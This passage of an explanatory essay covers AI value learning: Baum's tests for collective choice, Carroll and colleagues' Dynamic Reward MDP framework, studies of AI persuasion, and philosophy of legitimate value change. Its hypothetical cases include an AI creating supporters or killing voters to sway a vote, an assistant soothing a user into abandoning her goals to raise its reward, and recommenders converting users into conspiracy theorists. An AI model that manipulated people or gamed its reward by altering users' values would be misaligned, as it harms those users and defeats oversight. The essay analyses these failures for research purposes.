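- **Existing choices.** Does the society's existing process of collective choice support or oppose the action? A law against murder that a democracy has passed would count against killing.
- **Quality of the process.** Does the action improve or worsen the rules for standing, measurement or aggregation? On this test, the campaign for women's suffrage was good, and preventing eligible people from voting is bad.
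- **Independent ethics.** Is the action good or bad according to an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what society chooses?

If all living adults have standing, killing is neutral on the second test, because the dead have no standing and the process still measures everyone who does. Keeping someone from voting, by contrast, means the process fails to measure a person who has standing. In an authoritarian country whose laws don't come from any collective choice, the killing isn't wrong by the first test either. It is wrong only by the third, and Baum concludes that AI ethics shouldn't rely entirely on collective choice.

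The verdict on the second test changes if the roster is fixed at a set date. Anyone killed after that date stays on the roster, so killing them before the AI has recorded their values is bad for the same reason as keeping a voter from the polls. Designers could therefore set up the procedure to count killing as a fault. They would still need the third test to explain the worst thing about murder, which is not the loss of data about the victim's values.

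Creating supporters might pass all three tests. Existing laws against murder don't cover copying software, and the second test seems as neutral about births as about deaths if everyone alive has standing. Creating the new minds would be acceptable under some ethical theories if they were happy. An AI could then control the vote by creating ten billion contented supporters of its favourite policy, without failing any of the tests, unless society had already passed a law on digital reproduction.

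### Limiting what the vote decides

Baum rejects doing nothing, but he sees little need to protect existing systems that follow society's values, because most are small research projects. He wants governments to monitor the technology and act when such systems become important. Good designers, police, journalists and diplomats could help prevent bad manipulations, though they would have to agree on which ones were bad.

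Designers could also stop basing the AI's goals on people's values. An AI that tried to maximise happiness, for example, would gain nothing by killing people for their opinions. Baum warns that someone could manipulate this goal too, by changing how much happiness beings can feel. The goal also makes creating new minds more important. Shulman and Bostrom say that simple utilitarianism, followed perfectly, would require humans to give all their resources to digital minds that could make better use of them, even if humanity died out. Baum noted in his earlier paper that designers who abandon collective choice still have to decide whether to count future generations or the AI itself.

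His last option is a hybrid in which the AI would mainly try to maximise total happiness, but would follow society's wishes wherever that didn't significantly reduce the total. This would rule out killing happy people to win a vote, unless replacing them with happier ones made up for the loss. It would do less to stop the AI from creating happy supporters, since they would increase the total and could also vote.

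A different compromise would divide resources instead of decisions. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit from them enormously and 0.01% to humans. Someone who cared only about total well-being would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might consider it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

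The agreement is hard to keep once digital minds outnumber humans and can vote to end it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and would design their successors to want the same. By Baum's definition this would be manipulation, even though its purpose is to protect a minority. Shulman and Bostrom think the outcome might be defensible, but they ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind to consent. Parents routinely teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents altered a child's genes to make sure of it.

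## When the same people's values are changed

An AI that learns values from a fixed group of people can still affect what it learns by changing what those people value. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its training rewards Alice's eventual satisfaction, the assistant may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her of them. Alice ends up eating burgers without guilt and sincerely approves of how the assistant behaved, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

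This example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Micah Carroll and colleagues ask which version of Alice the assistant should try to satisfy.

### One event, several scores

Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

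$$\langle \mathcal S,\Theta,\mathcal A,\mathcal T,R_\theta\rangle,\qquad \mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of states and $\mathcal A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states $\theta$ the person could be in, which cover preferences, beliefs and moods. $\mathcal T$ gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change both. $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the score someone in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to an event. Alice can therefore score the same burger differently before and after her cognitive state changes, and the designers have to decide which score counts. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

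In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob scores being left alone at 10 and a video at −100. But watching a video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being left alone at −100 and a video at 100. If the system then leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give such a system. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the scores add up like this:

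| Objective | Whose scores count | Never show videos | Always show videos | What the system does |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Real-time Reward | Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 | Shows them |
| Final Reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Shows them |
| Initial Reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Natural Shifts Reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
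| Constrained RT Reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not change him | 30 | Forbidden | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic Reward | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | 10 (first step) | −100 (first step) | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged Reward | Whichever Bob the designers pick | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on their pick |
| ParetoUD | Both Bobs, each with a veto | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Leaves him alone |

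Five of the eight seem to get Bob's case right, but each of these goes wrong elsewhere.

### How each objective fails

Under **Real-time Reward**, showing Bob the videos loses 100 at first and gains 100 at every later step. Over two steps that totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, so the system shows the videos only when there are three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where one action changes a person permanently. If the changed person can give a higher average reward than the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

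The AI may influence a person even if every version of that person objects. In another example, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction by five points. Over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping totals $0+20+25=45$.

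**Final Reward** gives the system even more freedom, because Bob's earlier objections never count. Showing him even a single video is justified, at 100 against 10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, since raters judge a chatbot's response after reading it, by which time it has had a chance to persuade them.

**Initial Reward** ignores later changes in Bob's values, which is a problem if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them. The system will keep showing him conspiracy videos, and if he recovers, it will try to convert him back. The paper calls this reward lock-in. The objective can also push people away from their initial values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system talks him into it and keeps him writing, however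 miserable he becomes, because that was his ambition.

Under **Natural Shifts Reward**, the system lets people change as they would have without it. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him one more video, which he currently wants. It then stops, because without the system he would have lost interest by then. But the system still pushes the reluctant poet into poetry, and it can't help people change for the better unless they would have done so on their own.

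**Constrained RT Reward** forbids the system from altering how the person's values develop. This rules out manipulation, but in most of the paper's examples it also rules out doing anything at all.

**Myopic Reward** prevents long-term scheming by removing long-term planning, which makes the system less capable. It still allows influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click but makes users distrust the site later. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. For example, a video site's system may choose each video based on how much longer it predicts the user will stay. If engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving much like a system that plans the whole session.

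**Privileged Reward** works only if the designers pick the right version of the person. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which uses an idealised version, as an example of this approach.

**ParetoUD** allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction (the "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability"):

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

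Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of a person without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. For example, if Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, the system may encourage either career, provided that the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all consider staying undecided the worst outcome. But a single version that disagrees can block all influence, as the original Bob does.

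Several of these objectives also depend on what counts as doing nothing, but a recommender system has to show people something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction in their clickbait example, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that a cleverer formula could not settle the matter. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

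These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but any rule that uses only states, actions and scores must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues concede that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. A designer could add more detail to the model, but would first need to know which details matter.

### An earlier self as a respondent

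Choosing between a person's earlier and later values is much like choosing which person to ask. The child who asked its mother chose someone who would set it an easy goal, while a system trained on Final Reward can make Bob easy to please and then ask him. The remedies are also similar. Initial Reward resembles counting everyone alive on a set date, and Natural Shifts Reward resembles counting the people who would have existed without the AI.

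Adding up scores from different selves also encourages tactical voting. If the original Bob knew the system added his scores to the later Bob's, he could claim that a video was worth −1,000 to him. Three videos would then total −800, and the system would leave him alone. But the later Bob could claim 1,000 for each video he sees, which would raise the total to 1,000, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

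The two cases differ because Bob's two selves are one person, who can agree to change, while the voters an AI removes can't agree to become the voters who replace them. Diana, for example, can hire a trainer and tell it to ignore her complaints, and she will enjoy or regret the result herself. The DR-MDP can't directly express a person's preferences about being changed. Its reward functions score what the system does but don't separately score the change from one reward function to another, so there is no direct way to record that Bob would tolerate the videos if they didn't alter him. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences to the model.

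Consent doesn't settle everything, though. Alice consented to an assistant that would overrule her and later withdrew her consent, so we again have to decide which Alice the assistant should listen to. People may also agree to a change without being able to judge what it will be like. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of someone who expects parenthood to alter their values and has to decide whether to follow their present or future values.

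Even deliberately changing one's own values is puzzling. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts the puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If my new values follow from my old ones, I haven't really changed, but if they don't, the change seems to be something that happened to me. Callard answers that the dependence can run the other way, with my earlier efforts depending on the values I am trying to acquire. A student who can't yet hear what is good about an opera may keep listening because she suspects there is something to hear. Her later appreciation explains what she was trying to do, even though she didn't have it when she started.

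### How far AI can move people's answers

The experiment with simulated users showed that training can reward a chatbot for influencing people. AI can influence real people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the four studies, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

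In the first two studies, the AI models moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further, although they had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Many of them returned to practice for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them, but their one-point gain could have been chance. Among people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

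The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its factual claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

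Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Of those people, 2,782 rated the same proposals. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

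The values a value learner infers will therefore depend on when it collects its data. A survey straight after the conversation would record nearly the whole shift, while one the next year would record very little. But people may talk to an assistant far more often than once a year. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 12.9 points and 40% of the total shift is left a month later. If the effects add up, someone who has such a conversation every month will eventually be 8.6 points from their original view just before each new conversation, when the influence is weakest. Real effects may shrink with repetition, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation.

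These studies mostly measured opinions about policy, which depend on beliefs as well as values. Someone who learns that a policy is cheaper than they thought may support it more without valuing anything differently. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change in reward function, but current methods for learning rewards don't separate beliefs from values.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. About 50 people rated moral questions before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for a particular judgement, and also had a neutral conversation for comparison. On an index of movement towards the chatbot's position, the average was 0.087 after the persuasive conversation and −0.020 after the neutral one. Two weeks later, the averages were 0.158 and 0.030. The later difference was only just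 statistically significant, and the small sample excluded two outliers, so the result needs replicating.

A designer can't decide whether to prevent a change based only on how long it lasts. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether an AI-guided conversation could make people more willing to accept that they could be wrong. In a study of 400 people, the conversation had a moderate effect that was just as large 14 days later. Many people would welcome that change.

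### How the change came about

Carroll and colleagues refer to work by Nora Ammann on which changes of value are legitimate. One way to decide this is to judge a change by how it came about rather than by whether the new values are better. Any judgment of the new values has to rely on some values, and a change may be bad by the old values and good by the new ones. On a procedural account like this, legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

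Three people come to prefer blunt criticism. Ana suspects she has been missing something, asks her assistant to be blunt for a month, and finds she likes it. Ben joins a company that isolates and humiliates new staff until they praise its blunt culture. Carl's assistant gets slightly blunter every week because short replies cost less to produce, and after a year gentle criticism sounds evasive to him.

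Ana's change is legitimate and Ben's isn't, even though they now want the same thing. Carl's case is harder to judge. Nobody forced him, and he could have changed a setting, but he never noticed that anything was happening, so he had no reason to look for it. Influence from AI seems more likely to resemble Carl's case than Ben's, so a test that detects only coercion would miss most of it.

A change to someone's values may be acceptable even if they can't stop it partway through. For example, someone with an addiction may choose a clinic that won't let them leave for a month, and may endorse the change both before and after. But relaxing the requirement that people be able to stop the change is risky, because a system could then claim that the person would eventually have agreed. Keeping the requirement strict rules out some good changes, such as instantly making everyone peaceful at the press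 of a button.

A system can also wrong people by preventing a legitimate change. If Ana's assistant had treated her original taste for gentleness as final and quietly softened every blunt reply, as Initial Reward encourages it to do, she would never have found out what she was missing.

Robert Noggle's survey, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, groups philosophers' accounts of what goes wrong in manipulation into three families: it bypasses a person's reason, tricks them into a mistake, or puts pressure on them. A single conversation can be acceptable by one of these standards and fail another. An AI that argues with facts and figures addresses a person's reason, but if some of the figures are false, it also tricks them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

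Preferences can also change without persuasion. People form adaptive preferences in response to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected to such preferences because people form them without noticing, rather than by deliberately trying to want what is available. A value learner often controls what is available. If an assistant stops offering gentle criticism, some users may stop wanting it, and their ratings will then make the change look right.

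Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replied that many such preferences are rational, and that one test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. People who lose their sight or move to a small town often come to value what their new life offers, and it would be insulting to ignore those values. But the test works badly if the influence also affects how people reflect, as it might with Bob. A stricter test would ask whether the person still endorses the preference after learning where it came from. Alice might reconsider if she learned that her assistant had soothed her because her satisfaction raised its score.

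### The objection from education

Schools, books and friends all change what people value, and few people want to be protected from this influence. Baum's definition of manipulation even covers teaching ethics. If an AI is never allowed to affect anyone's values, it can't be a tutor or a therapist, and it could hardly answer a question about animal farming.

The usual reply is that a good teacher changes minds in an acceptable way. She gives reasons her students can check, tells them about opposing views, and lets them disagree without punishment, while a cult leader might teach the same doctrine without doing any of these things.

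This reply seems right, but some cases remain difficult. Children don't choose their schools, and their parents shape their values long before they could consent. Perhaps such teaching is legitimate because it prepares children to question it later. The persuasion experiments are also hard to classify, because the AI was instructed to provide information, which is what teachers do too. Distinguishing its persuasion from teaching would depend on whether its claims were true, whether it mentioned evidence for the other side, and whether people had time to check.

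An AI can change people's values legitimately and still violate neutrality. Suppose an assistant uses only accurate, balanced arguments to convince its users that blunt criticism is better for them, and then learns its values from their ratings. It has treated its users well, but it has also shifted the values it learns in a direction it could predict.

One safeguard is to have a randomly chosen group of people not discuss a question with the assistant, and to learn the answer from them. The control groups in persuasion experiments already serve this purpose. The method is a practical version of Natural Shifts Reward and has the same drawback. If the assistant has taught everyone else something true and important, the system will learn from the only people who haven't heard it.
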